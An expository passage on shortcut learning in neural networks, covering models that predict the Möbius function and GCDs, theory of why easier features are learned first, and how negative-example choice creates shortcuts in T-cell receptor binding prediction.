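The argument works for any prime p. Among squarefree numbers, one in p + 1 is a multiple of p, compared with one in p among all numbers. A multiple of p is therefore p/(p + 1) times as likely to be squarefree as a number in general, and a non-multiple is p²/(p² − 1) times as likely. With several primes, these factors multiply together. His printed general formula has 1/(p + 1) in place of p/(p + 1), apparently by a slip. It would give 20.3% for even numbers, which contradicts his own, correct figure of 40.5%.

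With the primes 2 and 3, the probabilities are as follows.

| Number | Share of all numbers | Probability of being squarefree | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even, multiple of 3 | 1/6 | 30.4% | not squarefree |
| Even, not a multiple of 3 | 1/3 | 45.6% | not squarefree |
| Odd, multiple of 3 | 1/6 | 60.8% | squarefree |
| Odd, not a multiple of 3 | 1/3 | 91.2% | squarefree |

Adding the remainder after division by 3 changes the probabilities a good deal but never moves one across 50%, so every guess stays the same and the accuracy remains 70.26%.

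Using further primes adds very little accuracy. Half of all even numbers are multiples of 4, whatever their remainders when divided by odd primes, so the best guess for an even number is always that it has a square factor. Among odd numbers, the guess changes mainly for multiples of 15 that have another small factor. About 44% of odd multiples of 105 are squarefree, for example, but only one number in 210 is an odd multiple of 105. By his calculation, the first 25 primes together raise the accuracy to only 70.34%. The model's 70.64% is consistent with this, because the published breakdown of its answers covers 20,000 numbers, which gives a sampling error of about 0.3 percentage points.

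The formula also explains the failure with the second hundred primes. Being a multiple of 547 multiplies the probability by 547/548, and a number up to 10¹³ has at most four prime factors that large. The probability stays close to 60.8% for every number, so the best guess is always "squarefree".

#### The model's answers differ from the parity rule

The model's accuracy matches that of the parity rule, but the breakdown by class shows that it did not simply apply that rule. The parity rule correctly classifies 67% of squarefree numbers and 76% of the others, while the model correctly classified 78% (9,473 of 12,164) and 59% (4,654 of 7,836). The model answered "squarefree" for 63% of all the numbers tested, but only about half of the numbers tested were odd, so it must have given this answer for more than 2,000 even numbers.

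Such answers barely lower accuracy if the model chose the right even numbers. An even number that is not a multiple of 3, 5 or 7 has a 48.5% probability of being squarefree, so either answer is right about half the time. If the model had accepted the same number of even numbers but ignored every odd prime except 3, its accuracy would have been about a percentage point lower. The model therefore probably used some larger primes too, even though they did not help its score. The shuffling test measured only accuracy, so it could easily have missed this. A table of the model's answers by the small factors of each number would show whether the model used those primes.

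### A model whose rule shows in its answers

Charton (2023) had already analysed models this way in *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, and Lowry-Duda used his code. Charton trained four-layer transformers to find the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers up to a million, written as digits in a fixed base. In base 10, his model was right for 84.7% of random pairs. The chance level here is again 6/π², or 60.8%, which is the probability that two random numbers have a GCD of 1.

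To see what the model had learned, Charton built a second test set in which every GCD from 1 to 100 was equally common. The base-10 model got only 13 of the 100 right. It gave the same answer to nearly every pair with the same GCD, and that answer was the GCD's largest divisor from a short list of products of 2s and 5s (1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20 and so on). For example, it answered 1 when the GCD was 7, and 5 when the GCD was 15.

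The last digits of a base-10 number show whether products of 2s and 5s divide it, so the model could compare the endings of the two numbers and ignore the rest. A GCD of k has probability 6/(π²k²), and adding this up over the list of such GCDs gives 84.3%, close to the measured accuracy. Results in other bases also fit this explanation. In base 31, a prime, the last digit shows only whether a number is divisible by 31, and accuracy was 61.3%. In base 60 it was 95.0%, but the model still got only 28 of the 100 GCDs right.

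Charton could work out the model's rule from its inputs and outputs because the model had many possible answers. An answer of 5 for a pair whose GCD is 15 shows that the model detected the factor of 5 and missed the factor of 3. A "yes" or "no" to the squarefree question reveals much less, and many different rules would produce similar scores.

The GCD rule also depended on the training data. When Charton made all GCDs equally common in training, accuracy on random pairs went from 81% to 6% to 4% over three successive evaluations. The model still sorted pairs into groups by their shared factors of 2 and 5, but it kept changing its answer for each group. For pairs that share neither factor, the answer changed from 1 to a mixture of 11 and 19, and then to 73. The smallest GCD in each group is the best guess with ordinary data because it is by far the most common, but with balanced data all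 the GCDs in a group are equally common.

### Removing the easier component

A model with no information about the sign can still beat the constant answer on the Möbius function. If it predicts 0 for even numbers and +1 for odd ones, it is correct for 59.47% of the even numbers and 40.53% of the odd ones, which averages exactly 50%.

The remainder on division by 3 does help here. An odd multiple of 3 has a Möbius value of 0 with a probability of 39.2%, while 1 and −1 each have a probability of 30.4%. Guessing 0 for these numbers therefore raises the accuracy to about 51.5%. The transformer's accuracy of 50.98% is no higher, so it is not evidence that the model had learned anything about the sign.

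Lowry-Duda tested this by training and testing new models on squarefree numbers only, which removed the easier question of whether a number is squarefree. Every answer was then +1 or −1, so chance was 50%, and the models' accuracy was about 50%. He points out that the graph of these results resembles the one for all numbers only by coincidence. A score near 51% is 12 points above chance when 0 is a possible answer, but roughly at chance for squarefree numbers. All of the original model's success had come from recognising numbers with a square factor.

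The original model's answers are consistent with this. In the evaluation he reports in detail, it recognised 38% of the numbers with value +1 and 20% of those with value −1, but the balance between the signs shifted during training without a consistent pattern. As with Charton's model trained on balanced data, nothing favoured one answer over the other.

The same check works for any target that combines an easy question with a hard one. Researchers keep only the examples that have the same answer to the easy question, recalculate the chance level, and then train and test again. A score above the new chance level must come from the hard question or from another easier test in the remaining data. Another easier test is a concern when researchers construct the examples themselves. Suppose someone generated squarefree numbers by multiplying up to four different primes, chosen from the 56 primes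 up to 263. Of the 396,606 possible products, 93% have an even number of prime factors, so always answering +1 would score 93%.

### Predicting and computing

Lowry-Duda thinks the explanation was hard to find because mathematicians asked the wrong question about the model. When he discussed it with colleagues, they tended to look for ways to compute the Möbius function from the remainders. The best known general way to compute it is to factor the number. But the model was trained to predict the value, and it could do that using any correlation, even one that is useless for computing the answer. In his talk, Lowry-Duda concludes that high accuracy does not imply understanding, but says he did learn something about how squarefree numbers are distributed, largely from the model.

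He ended the 2025 paper with a challenge to train a model that tells +1 from −1 with probability above 51%. The model's inputs must be computable in time polynomial in the number of digits. This rules out supplying the factorisation, since no known method finds it that fast.

As worded, the challenge has an easy solution for numbers of the size he used. Every prime has a Möbius value of −1, and computers can test primality in polynomial time. About 3.5% of the numbers up to 10¹³ are prime, which is 5.7% of the squarefree ones. A rule that answers −1 for primes and +1 for all other squarefree numbers is right about every prime and every number with value +1, which together make up 55.7% of squarefree numbers. This advantage shrinks as numbers grow because primes become rarer, but the rule stays above 51% up to roughly 10⁷⁰. To test for more than this shortcut, the challenge would have to use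 much larger numbers.

### Limits on learning the sign

For some standard learning methods, there is a proof that they can't learn the sign. Pozdnyakov (2026), in *On (Not) Learning the Möbius Function*, considers three kinds:

- kernel methods, which fit a weighted combination of fixed features;
- gradient descent with random noise added at every step;
- algorithms that learn about the target only through approximate correlations with functions of their choice.

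The input represents a number either by its remainders for d different primes or by its d digits in a fixed prime base. Each remainder or digit becomes a point on a circle, like an hour on a clock face. The numbers cover the whole range that the input can represent, so every combination occurs exactly once.

One of the theorems covers fully connected networks of any depth and width, with random Gaussian starting weights. It assumes that the number of training steps and the precision of the gradients grow at most polynomially with d. It compares the trained network's squared error with that of always predicting 0. For any fixed power of 1/d, the probability that the network's error is lower by that margin tends to zero as d grows. With remainders as input, this probability falls faster than any power of 1/d.

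Recognising squarefree numbers doesn't help with this benchmark. If +1 and −1 are equally likely, 0 is still the prediction with the lowest expected squared error, even for a number known to be squarefree. The theorem is therefore compatible with the transformer's 50.98%, which is its share of exact answers. Pozdnyakov likewise says of those experiments that a network may detect squarefree numbers to some extent and still learn nothing about the sign.

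The proof relies on a symmetry of the training procedure, which has no preferred direction on any circle. Rotating a circle adds a constant to one of the remainders, so the procedure must perform equally well on the Möbius function and on every version of it with rotated inputs. A method that could learn the Möbius function could therefore learn the whole family. But any fixed function has, on average, almost no correlation with the members of the family, so each training step provides almost no information about which member is the target. Harold Davenport proved the required bound on these correlations for remainders in 1937.

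A recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis strengthens some of these results. The hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that the values of the Möbius function cancel about as well as coin flips would. Levent Alpöge released the proof, found with Anthropic's model Claude, in November 2026, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies it as correct. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for a family of related functions, as Rubinstein (2026) explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Pozdnyakov had noted that this generalised hypothesis would improve his bounds, and the improvement is now unconditional. A kernel method that receives remainders needs a number of examples that grows roughly like the square root of the range, and so exponentially with the number of digits.

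Another theorem with a similar conclusion applies less directly. In *Arithmetic Functions and Learning Theory*, Burstein, Iosevich and Sant (2026) prove that a method needs a number of examples proportional to R to succeed on every function in a large class of functions on the squarefree numbers up to R. The class includes the Möbius function, but also a vast number of functions with no pattern at all. As they acknowledge, the theorem does not show that the Möbius function by itself requires that many examples.

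Burstein and colleagues' numerical comparison is more informative here. They used a ratio that is about 0.80 for random signs and lower for functions dominated by a few repeating patterns. For numbers up to a million, the ratio was 0.798 for the Möbius function and 0.158 for the squarefree question (after subtracting the average). The squarefree question has strong repeating patterns, such as the one with period 4, and the sign of the Möbius function looks random by this measure.

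Pozdnyakov's theorems don't rule out several ways to learn the sign. A method could use a different encoding, break the rotational symmetry or train in a way outside the three categories. A transformer like Lowry-Duda's, which learns its own representation of each digit and trains on small random batches, can do all three. The theorems also apply only when d is large enough, and they don't specify how large. Pozdnyakov still expects that no method will learn the Möbius function in any meaningful sense, whereas Lowry-Duda expects that someone will beat 51%.

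## Why training finds the easier test first

Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complex ones, which researchers call simplicity bias. *Position* (2026), a paper about how models change during training, summarises the evidence. Networks first learn differences between the average inputs of the classes, then correlations between pairs of input values, and only later more complex statistics. They also fit slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. The paper cautions that networks may instead favour patterns that occur often, and that simple patterns may just be the frequent ones in the data people collect. A good shortcut is usually both simple and frequent, so either preference could explain why networks learn it first.

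### How two features compete

Gradient descent adjusts a model's weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answers are. Suppose the right answer y is +1 or −1 and the model outputs a number f, whose sign is its answer. The product yf is the margin. It is positive when the answer is right, and larger when the model is more confident. With the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), each example pushes on the weights with a strength of

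1 / (1 + e^margin).

The strength is 0.5 at margin 0, about 0.05 at margin 3 and about 0.95 at margin −3. Examples that the model already classifies correctly by a wide margin therefore have little further effect on training.

The model now has two input features. The first is an easier test that equals y on 95% of examples and −y on the other 5%. The second is always right but faint, equal to 0.1y. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, and both weights start at zero. At first every example pushes on the weights with strength 0.5, so the weight on the easier test grows at a rate of 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.45, and the weight on the faint feature grows at a rate of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Because the faint feature is also a tenth the size, its contribution to the output grows 90 times more slowly, even though it is the better predictor.

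Once the easier test alone produces a margin of about 3, each ordinary example pushes with strength 0.05. The exceptions, on which the easier test fails, have a margin of −3 and push with strength 0.95. They are 19 times rarer but push about 20 times harder, so the two groups' pushes on the easier test's weight cancel out and it stops growing. Both groups still push towards the faint feature, but their total strength has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.09, and half of that comes from the exceptions, which are 5% of the examples.

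If a share λ of the training examples are exceptions to the easier test, the margin from that test stops growing at log((1 − λ)/λ). The examples still push the classifier towards the target task, with a total strength of 2λ(1 − λ). Without exceptions, the margin can keep growing, and the remaining push tends to zero.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" for the way frequent features slow down the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives an extreme example in which a network with 500 hidden units sorts points in a plane into two classes. When a straight line could separate the classes, the network used only the points' horizontal position. After a slight shift of the points, no straight line could separate the classes, and the network used the vertical position too.

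### The exclusive-or theorem

In the two-feature example, the target was only a fainter signal. Usually it is also more complex. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed such a case from start to finish in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Each example has d inputs, all +1 or −1. The target y is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two inputs. It is +1 if they differ and −1 if they are the same, so y = −x₁x₂. The third input, x₃, equals y in a fraction 1 − λ of the examples. The remaining inputs are random noise.

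The network has two layers. Each neuron in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise (a "ReLU"). The second layer multiplies each neuron's output by another weight and averages the results. LaBonte and Muthukumar trained both layers together by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a random batch of examples at each step to estimate the best direction in which to change the weights. Every batch was new, so the network could not memorise its training data.

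The third input, x₃, agrees with y more often than not, so the average of yx₃ is 1 − 2λ, and the first training step pushes the weights on x₃ in a consistent direction. Neither x₁ nor x₂ provides such a signal alone. When x₁ is +1, for example, y equals −x₂, which is +1 as often as −1, and the same holds with x₁ and x₂ swapped. A neuron therefore learns about the target only by combining the two. If it weights x₁ positively and x₂ negatively, it responds most to one of the two cases in which they differ. Training strengthens this combination in proportion to how far the neuron's weights already point that way, which is very little when they start at random. Both kinds of weight then grow exponentially, but x₃ has a head start of roughly √d, ignoring logarithmic factors.

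The proof divides training into three phases:

- In a very short first phase, each neuron's weight on x₃ takes the same sign as its second-layer weight. Every neuron then moves the output in the direction of x₃.
- The weights on x₃ grow exponentially, until the network's answer to a typical input is simply x₃. This takes a number of steps proportional to log log d, divided by the learning rate.
- For most of the run, the margin is positive where x₃ is right and about equally negative where it is wrong. The weights on x₃ keep growing, but more slowly, as ordinary examples lose their push. The growth of the XOR weights becomes exponentially small in the margin.

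The theorem applies when λ shrinks faster than 1/log d as the number of inputs d grows, and it also has conditions on the network's width, starting weights, learning rate and batch size. With a probability that tends to 1, the trained network's accuracy tends to 1 on examples where x₃ agrees with the target and to 0 on examples where x₃ disagrees. Its overall accuracy is close to 1 − λ, which also tends to 1.

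Margalit Glasgow had already proved that the same kind of network learns the XOR in about as many steps when x₃ carries no information, so the XOR is not too hard for this network. A lack of exceptions doesn't explain the failure either, since a single batch contains more than d of them if λ is, for example, 1/(log d)². However, the theorem describes the network at one point in training and does not rule out the network learning the target later.

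### When exceptions stay common

LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network does learn the target if λ stays constant as d grows. In that case, the weights on x₃ overshoot the point at which exceptions and ordinary examples balance, then start to shrink, which weakens the suppression of the XOR weights. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough λ, several of the ten neurons learned the XOR around step 500. With 50 neurons, the network eventually classified both groups perfectly. Some neurons still responded to x₃, so the network had learned the target while keeping the shortcut.

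They also derived a formula for a single idealised neuron. Write m for the balancing margin log((1 − λ)/λ) and w for the initial size of the XOR weights. The XOR weights overtake the weight on x₃ after a time of about

log(√m / w) / (2λ(1 − λ)m),

where time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The table applies these formulas with w = 0.01.

| Share of exceptions (λ) | Margin at which the easier test stops growing | Push left for the target, relative to the start | Time until the target overtakes |
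|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.4 | 64% | 11 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 36% | 13 |
| 5% | 2.9 | 19% | 18 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 4% | 59 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 0.4% | 404 |

Cutting exceptions from 20% to 5% less than doubles the time, but cutting them from 1% to 0.1% multiplies it by almost seven. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, found a similar threshold in experiments with more complex functions of +1 and −1 inputs. Learning time changed little as the easier test agreed more often with the target, until agreement passed a certain level and the time rose sharply. Even with 99% agreement, the networks eventually learned the target perfectly. Learning was also slower when the easier test was almost as complex as the target.

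λ is the easier test's error rate on a dataset. If every positive passes the test, its only errors are the hard negatives, so λ = (1 − p)(1 − s), their share of all examples. In a balanced dataset where 2% of the negatives are hard, λ is 1%.

The exceptions in the XOR theorem are spread evenly over both classes, so the theorem doesn't cover this case directly, but a similar calculation applies to the examples that pass the easier test. In the balanced dataset, 98% of these are positive, so a network that uses only the easier test settles at an output of log 50, or about 3.9. Each positive then pushes the output up with a strength of 0.02, and each hard negative pushes it down with a strength of 0.98.

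The rarity of exceptions can't explain every shortcut, however. In Lee and Kim's prime-number data, nearly a fifth of the numbers were hard negatives for the three-factor rule, yet their network scored no better than that rule. The rule's factors were easy to read from the input.

### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated these two influences in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. A feature's predictivity is how often it indicates the right answer, and its availability is how easily a model can extract it from the input. In the example with the faint feature, the easier test had lower predictivity but higher availability.

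They generated each example from two numbers, a shortcut feature and a target feature. The sign of each number predicted the class. The target feature was right 90% of the time, and the shortcut was no more accurate. They placed each number along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional input and made the shortcut more available by multiplying it by a larger factor. In other experiments, they made the target feature less available by passing it through layers of a random network, so a model had to undo that transformation to recover the feature.

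The two features were correlated, so even the best possible classifier would use the shortcut to some extent. To measure the excess, Hermann and colleagues tested each model on a regular grid of 900 combinations of the two features. If A is the share of answers that match the sign of the shortcut and B the share that match the sign of the target feature, their reliance score is equivalent to

|2A − 1| − |2B − 1|.

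A model's score is 1 if it uses only the shortcut and −1 if it uses only the target feature. Its shortcut bias is its score minus the optimal classifier's score.

When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. With a large enough difference in availability, they relied more on the shortcut even though it was less predictive. In one dataset, the shortcut was right 85% of the time and was 64 times larger than the target feature. Among networks trained on this data, deeper ones were more biased toward the shortcut. Linear networks had little bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce one.

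The results also held for images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours represented the two features, and a standard image network (ResNet-18) relied too much on whichever shape covered more pixels. They also compared the network with an optimal classifier on photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. As they made the background a better predictor of the bird, the network's accuracy on birds against the "wrong" background fell much more steeply than the optimal classifier's. The network's accuracy improved when they enlarged the bird, deleted parts of the background or removed the background's colour. These changes affect how available the background is, so how well the background predicts the bird can't fully explain why the network relies on it.

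### What the kernel results add

Much of the theory of learning order uses the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one example changes a network's output on another. In extremely wide networks the kernel stays almost constant, and the output splits into components that train independently. With a squared-error loss, the error in each component shrinks like e^(−ηκt), where η is the learning rate, t is the time and κ is the component's eigenvalue. If one component's eigenvalue is ten times another's, its error will have fallen to 1% of its initial value when the other's is still at 63%.

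Hermann and colleagues used this method to prove that a two-layer ReLU network, unlike a linear network, is biased towards the more available of two equally predictive features. The proof approximates the kernel and assumes that the examples of each class lie close together. The bias appears only in the ninth derivative of their sensitivity measure, so the theorem establishes the direction of the bias but gives little idea of its size.

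Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, qualify the result for linear networks. They found that when examples vary within clusters, linear networks learn features of the larger clusters faster, because these features have larger eigenvalues. These features also have more influence after training has converged. If the cluster centres are perpendicular and have length 1, the weight after convergence on a cluster that contains a share π of the data is π/(v + π), where v is the variance within clusters. Every cluster gets a weight of 1 when v is 0, but when v is 0.05, a cluster with 45% of the data gets 0.9 and one with 5% gets 0.5.

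Lim and colleagues' result also limits the explanation based on the logistic loss. That loss keeps falling as margins widen, and one proposed remedy is to penalise large outputs. They proved that, in a linear network, a very strong penalty leads to the same decision boundary as squared-error training, and that boundary still favours the larger clusters. In image networks, they measured how closely labels aligned with the components that train fastest. Shortcut labels aligned better than the correct labels in the bird photographs and in a set of celebrity portraits. But they chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the networks' predictions, so the comparison confirms an explanation of known shortcuts and does not show that the measure can discover new ones.

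Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give a condition that combines frequency and strength. If the easier test agrees with the target on a share α of the examples, the network learns it first when

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c,

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the easier test and the target feature. With 95% agreement, the easier test needs to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the target feature, but with 60% agreement it needs to be five times as strong. Early in training, the expected loss is then below log 2, its value at margin 0, where the easier test is right and above log 2 where it is wrong. A high loss at this stage therefore shows that an example is an exception, and not necessarily that the target question is hard to answer for it.

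These accounts treat the kernel as fixed in their main theorems on learning speed, whereas the network in the XOR theorem changes its internal features as it learns. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* finds in its own kernel analysis that noise can overwhelm target features outside the main directions of variation in the data.

### The optimiser and the amount of data

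The learning order also depends on the training method. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares SGD with Muon, a newer optimiser that gives every direction in a weight update about the same size. In simplified linear networks, ordinary gradient descent learns components one at a time, from strongest to weakest, while a simplified version of Muon learns them all at the same speed.

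They then trained image networks on handwritten digits with one extra bright pixel, whose position also indicated the digit. When the pixel was faint, networks trained with SGD relied on the digit's shape for longer than those trained with Muon, and were more accurate on images without the pixel. When the pixel was bright enough, the networks trained with Muon did better. Removing the preference for strong features therefore helps when the strongest feature is the shortcut and hurts when it is the target.

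More data can also change which rule a model prefers. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression. An ideal learner minimises the total number of bits needed to describe its rule and correct the rule's errors. It chooses a more complex rule only when there are enough examples for the bits saved on corrections to exceed the extra bits in the description. Suppose the target rule always gives the right answer and takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a shortcut. If the shortcut fails on 5% of examples, the target rule saves about 0.29 bits per example and becomes the better choice after about 3,500 examples. If the shortcut fails on 1%, this takes about 12,400 examples.

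If the shortcut never fails, more data won't make the more complex rule worth learning. More data can even do harm by making a complex shortcut worth learning, such as recognising where each example came from. In experiments with coloured digits and hidden watermarks, networks switched between features in the order Marty and colleagues predicted.

### Slow to learn or out of reach

A classifier that scores no better than the easier test may be learning the target slowly or may be unable to learn it with the method in use, and the score is the same either way. The XOR network has close to 0% accuracy on the exceptions at the end of the theorem's training run, yet the same kind of network can learn the XOR when x₃ is uninformative. One way to distinguish slow learning from inability is to train on data where the easier test gives no information, as Lowry-Duda did with squarefree numbers. If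 the model learns the target there, the easier test was hindering it. If it fails, it may be unable to learn the target, though more training or a different set-up might still succeed.

If the target is only slow to learn, training for longer can help, as can giving the exceptions more weight, which raises the effective λ. Networks often learn both features, which makes another remedy possible. Qiu and colleagues found that separate groups of neurons represented the shortcut and the target, and that the shortcut neurons remained after the network had learned the target. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data reduced the weight on the shortcut neurons. This works only if the network has already learned useful features for the target.

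Other methods first have to find the exceptions. Just Train Twice trains a model briefly, treats its errors as probable exceptions and gives them more weight in a second round. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that the first round must last long enough for the model to rely on the shortcut, because errors made before then may not be exceptions. Qiu and colleagues constructed cases where the network learned the shortcut and the target at the same time, and methods of this kind failed completely.

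Fazla and Hashemi train one model to learn the shortcut and a second to learn what the first misses, then use both to select a small training set. They compared methods by accuracy on the combination of class and shortcut where each method did worst. With 10% of the bird photographs, their method reached 91.9%, against 81.2% for ordinary class-balanced training on all the photographs and 62.2% on a random tenth. Published results for last-layer retraining and Just Train Twice are 92.1% and 86.0%, but both methods used information about the shortcut in the validation data.

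*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a more general method. The method identifies the strongest directions in a trained network's weights, then trains again without updates in those directions, so the network has to find other features. This worked in a test with an extreme simplicity bias, but according to the paper, no generic solution to the problem is known.

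A training method can't learn the target if it gets no usable signal about it. The standard example is parity, which extends XOR to k inputs. The answer depends on whether an even or odd number of them are −1, and no smaller group of these inputs gives any information about it. With 100 inputs, there are 4,950 possible pairs but about 17 trillion groups of ten. Two different parities are also uncorrelated, so a method that learns only from noisy averages over the data can hardly tell which group is the right one. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) traces this argument to Kearns's work on statistical queries and explains that it also applies to gradient descent with noisy gradients. Pozdnyakov's proof that several standard methods can't learn the sign of the Möbius function also relies on very low correlations.

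When training provides no usable signal about the target task, giving more weight to the examples the shortcut gets wrong doesn't help. Retraining the last layer doesn't help either, because the network hasn't learned the target features. The researcher has to change the method, the input or the training signal. For example, solving linear equations modulo 2 can find which of d input bits determine a hidden parity from slightly more than d noise-free examples, even when gradient descent fails. A different encoding can also make a hard task trivial. If numbers are written in binary, the last digit shows whether they are odd or even.

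Learning easier tests first can help a network reach its target. Qiu and colleagues also studied "staircase" functions, which add up x₁, x₁x₂, x₁x₂x₃ and so on. Learning each term helps the network learn the next, so the learning time grows only polynomially with the number of inputs, compared with exponentially for a parity.

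## How the choice of negative examples creates or removes the easier test

Every integer above 1 is prime or composite, so a classifier for primes can use composites as negatives. Many other datasets record only positives. Biologists publish pairs of molecules that bind but seldom pairs that don't, and a social network stores friendships but not their absence. Researchers then have to generate the negatives, and their method determines which easier tests will distinguish positives from negatives.

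Four methods are common:

- **Random draws** take negatives from a large background collection. Most have little in common with the positives, so a rough check for relatedness rejects them. If the collection comes from a different source than the positives, recognising the source works too.
- **Shuffling** splits known positive pairs and recombines their members. Both classes then contain the same items, but some items may appear more often in one class than in the other.
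- **Measured negatives** come from experiments that looked for an effect and found none. They are scarce, and often come from different experiments than the positives.
- **Hard negatives** make a known easier test useless, but others may still work. *AI-driven computational methods and benchmarking for T-cell antigen identification* describes one kind, decoy peptides, which are chemically or structurally similar to known binders but do not bind.

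### T-cell receptors and their targets

T cells are immune cells that detect infected or cancerous cells. The body's cells display short protein fragments (peptides) on carrier molecules called MHC. Each T cell has a receptor that binds certain combinations of peptide and MHC, which are called its epitopes. The target task is to predict whether a receptor binds an epitope from their sequences. A reliable classifier would help researchers design vaccines and cancer therapies.

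The task is hard because T cells assemble the two chains of their receptors from varying gene segments, with random insertions and deletions where the segments join, so at least 10¹⁶ different receptors are possible. *Modeling TCR‐Epitope Recognition Specificity* (Gfeller, Racle and Roessner, 2026) counts only 79 epitopes for which researchers know both chains of at least 50 receptors. Experimentally confirmed non-binders are rare.

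#### Recognising the source

A simple way to get negatives is to take receptors from blood samples without knowing what they bind. Very few of them will bind any particular epitope, so almost all the negative labels are correct. But the positives come from other studies, with different donors and laboratory methods. These differences affect how often certain gene segments appear, and therefore the length and composition of the receptors. A classifier can use these features to identify which source a receptor came from, just as the pneumonia network identified the hospital.

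This easier test doesn't use the epitope, so it also works for epitopes absent from training. Gfeller and colleagues warn that it can make a model appear to generalise to new epitopes. Wang, Lu and Suo (2026), in *Bridging model performance and clinical utility in T cell receptor‐epitope binding prediction*, found evidence of such shortcuts when they evaluated 50 published models. Models trained with background negatives could do well on internal tests but did much worse when the negatives were specific to the epitopes.

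#### What shuffling leaves open

Shuffling creates negatives by pairing each receptor with epitopes other than its own. The same receptor then appears in both classes, so a classifier can no longer use the receptor's source to predict the label. It can still use the epitope, because some epitopes have a larger share of positives than others. A dataset from *NetTCR-2.1* (Montemurro, Jessen and Nielsen, 2022) has 2,541 positive pairs for six peptides, and pairing every receptor with the other five peptides gives 12,705 shuffled negatives. An influenza peptide accounts for 969 of the positives and a cytomegalovirus peptide for only 149.

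As a result, 38% of the pairs with the influenza peptide are positive, compared with 6% of those with the cytomegalovirus peptide. Ranking all the pairs by peptide alone would give an AUC of 0.72. Montemurro and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating a separate AUC for each peptide, which gives this ranking a score of 0.5.

Even when tested on a single peptide, a classifier can solve another easier test by recognising receptors that bind other peptides. Of the 2,392 shuffled negatives for the cytomegalovirus peptide, 969 (41%) are receptors that bind the influenza peptide. A classifier that recognised and rejected only those would have an AUC of 0.70. If it also recognised the 659 receptors for an Epstein–Barr virus peptide, its AUC would be 0.84, without having learned anything about what binds the cytomegalovirus peptide. Gfeller and colleagues therefore recommend taking shuffled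 negatives for training and testing from different epitopes.

Shuffling can also produce false negatives, because one receptor may bind several epitopes. Vandoren, Van Deuren and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for TCR Repertoire Epitope Annotation and Pattern Discovery*, consider this a weakness of both shuffled and random negatives, while Gfeller and colleagues expect few such errors. If a share f of the negatives are actually binders, a perfect classifier would have an AUC of about 1 − f/2, or 0.975 when f is 5%. This slightly understates how good the classifier is, whereas a source cue can give a high AUC to a classifier that can't predict binding.

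#### Training on one kind and testing on another

Montemurro and colleagues also used 12,848 measured negatives. These came from an experiment by 10X Genomics, which exposed T cells from four donors to 50 combinations of peptide and MHC. A receptor counted as negative if it bound none of them. For each peptide, the researchers trained one network with measured negatives, one with shuffled negatives and one with both. They tested each network on new positives with each kind of negative.

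The network trained on measured negatives did well against other measured negatives but much worse against shuffled ones. The network trained on shuffled negatives also did worse against measured ones. The network trained on both kinds did well on both tests, and on each it was only slightly worse than the network trained specifically for that test.

The first network had probably learned to separate receptors with a known target from those without one. All the shuffled negatives bind some peptide in the dataset, so a network using this easier test would wrongly accept them. Results from TCRbase, a simpler method that scores a receptor only by its similarity to known binders of the peptide, fit this explanation. It did about as well as a neural network against measured negatives, but significantly worse against shuffled ones. Measured negatives can therefore be easy to reject. Their source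 can also be a cue, since these all came from one experiment, while the positives also came from several databases.

Sometimes it is unclear whether a cue is a shortcut. In this dataset, 85% of the receptors that bind a melanoma peptide use a particular gene segment, compared with 5% of the negatives. A classifier that checked only for that segment would have an AUC of 0.90. Montemurro and colleagues could not tell whether this difference was biological or came from how the data were collected.

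They also paired each positive receptor with all six peptides and checked which pair scored highest. The correct peptide came first for 284 of 369 receptors (77%), whereas always choosing the influenza peptide would have been right for 37%. The success rate was 80–85% for the three most common peptides and 53–59% for the others. Knowing that a receptor came from a database of binders can't help identify its peptide, although recognising the particular study might, if different studies covered different peptides.

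#### Where the field stands

Researchers still disagree about which negatives to use. Wang and colleagues prefer shuffling because models trained with background receptors learn about the dataset. Gfeller and colleagues advise against shuffled negatives in benchmarks because real samples contain more than receptors for a few dozen well-studied epitopes. Both objections are sound, and another review, *Computational immunogenicity prediction for mRNA vaccines*, concludes that both methods are biased.

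Gfeller and colleagues propose an experiment that would avoid most of these problems. Researchers would mix T cells from one blood sample with a labelled copy of the epitope, then sequence both the cells that bind it and those that don't. The positives and negatives would come from the same donor and laboratory procedure, and the negatives would be as varied as in a real sample.

Studies agree more about epitopes that were absent from training. Wang and colleagues found that performance on these epitopes fell towards random guessing. Gfeller and colleagues report that every method using only sequences failed on them in a recent competition, IMMREP25. Methods that first predict the three-dimensional structure of the receptor and epitope together had some success, but only for some epitopes.

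### Predicting links in a graph

A graph consists of nodes, such as people, and links between them, such as friendships. In link prediction, a model receives some of the links and has to identify others that were withheld. The negative examples are pairs of nodes without a link, and researchers have usually drawn them at random.

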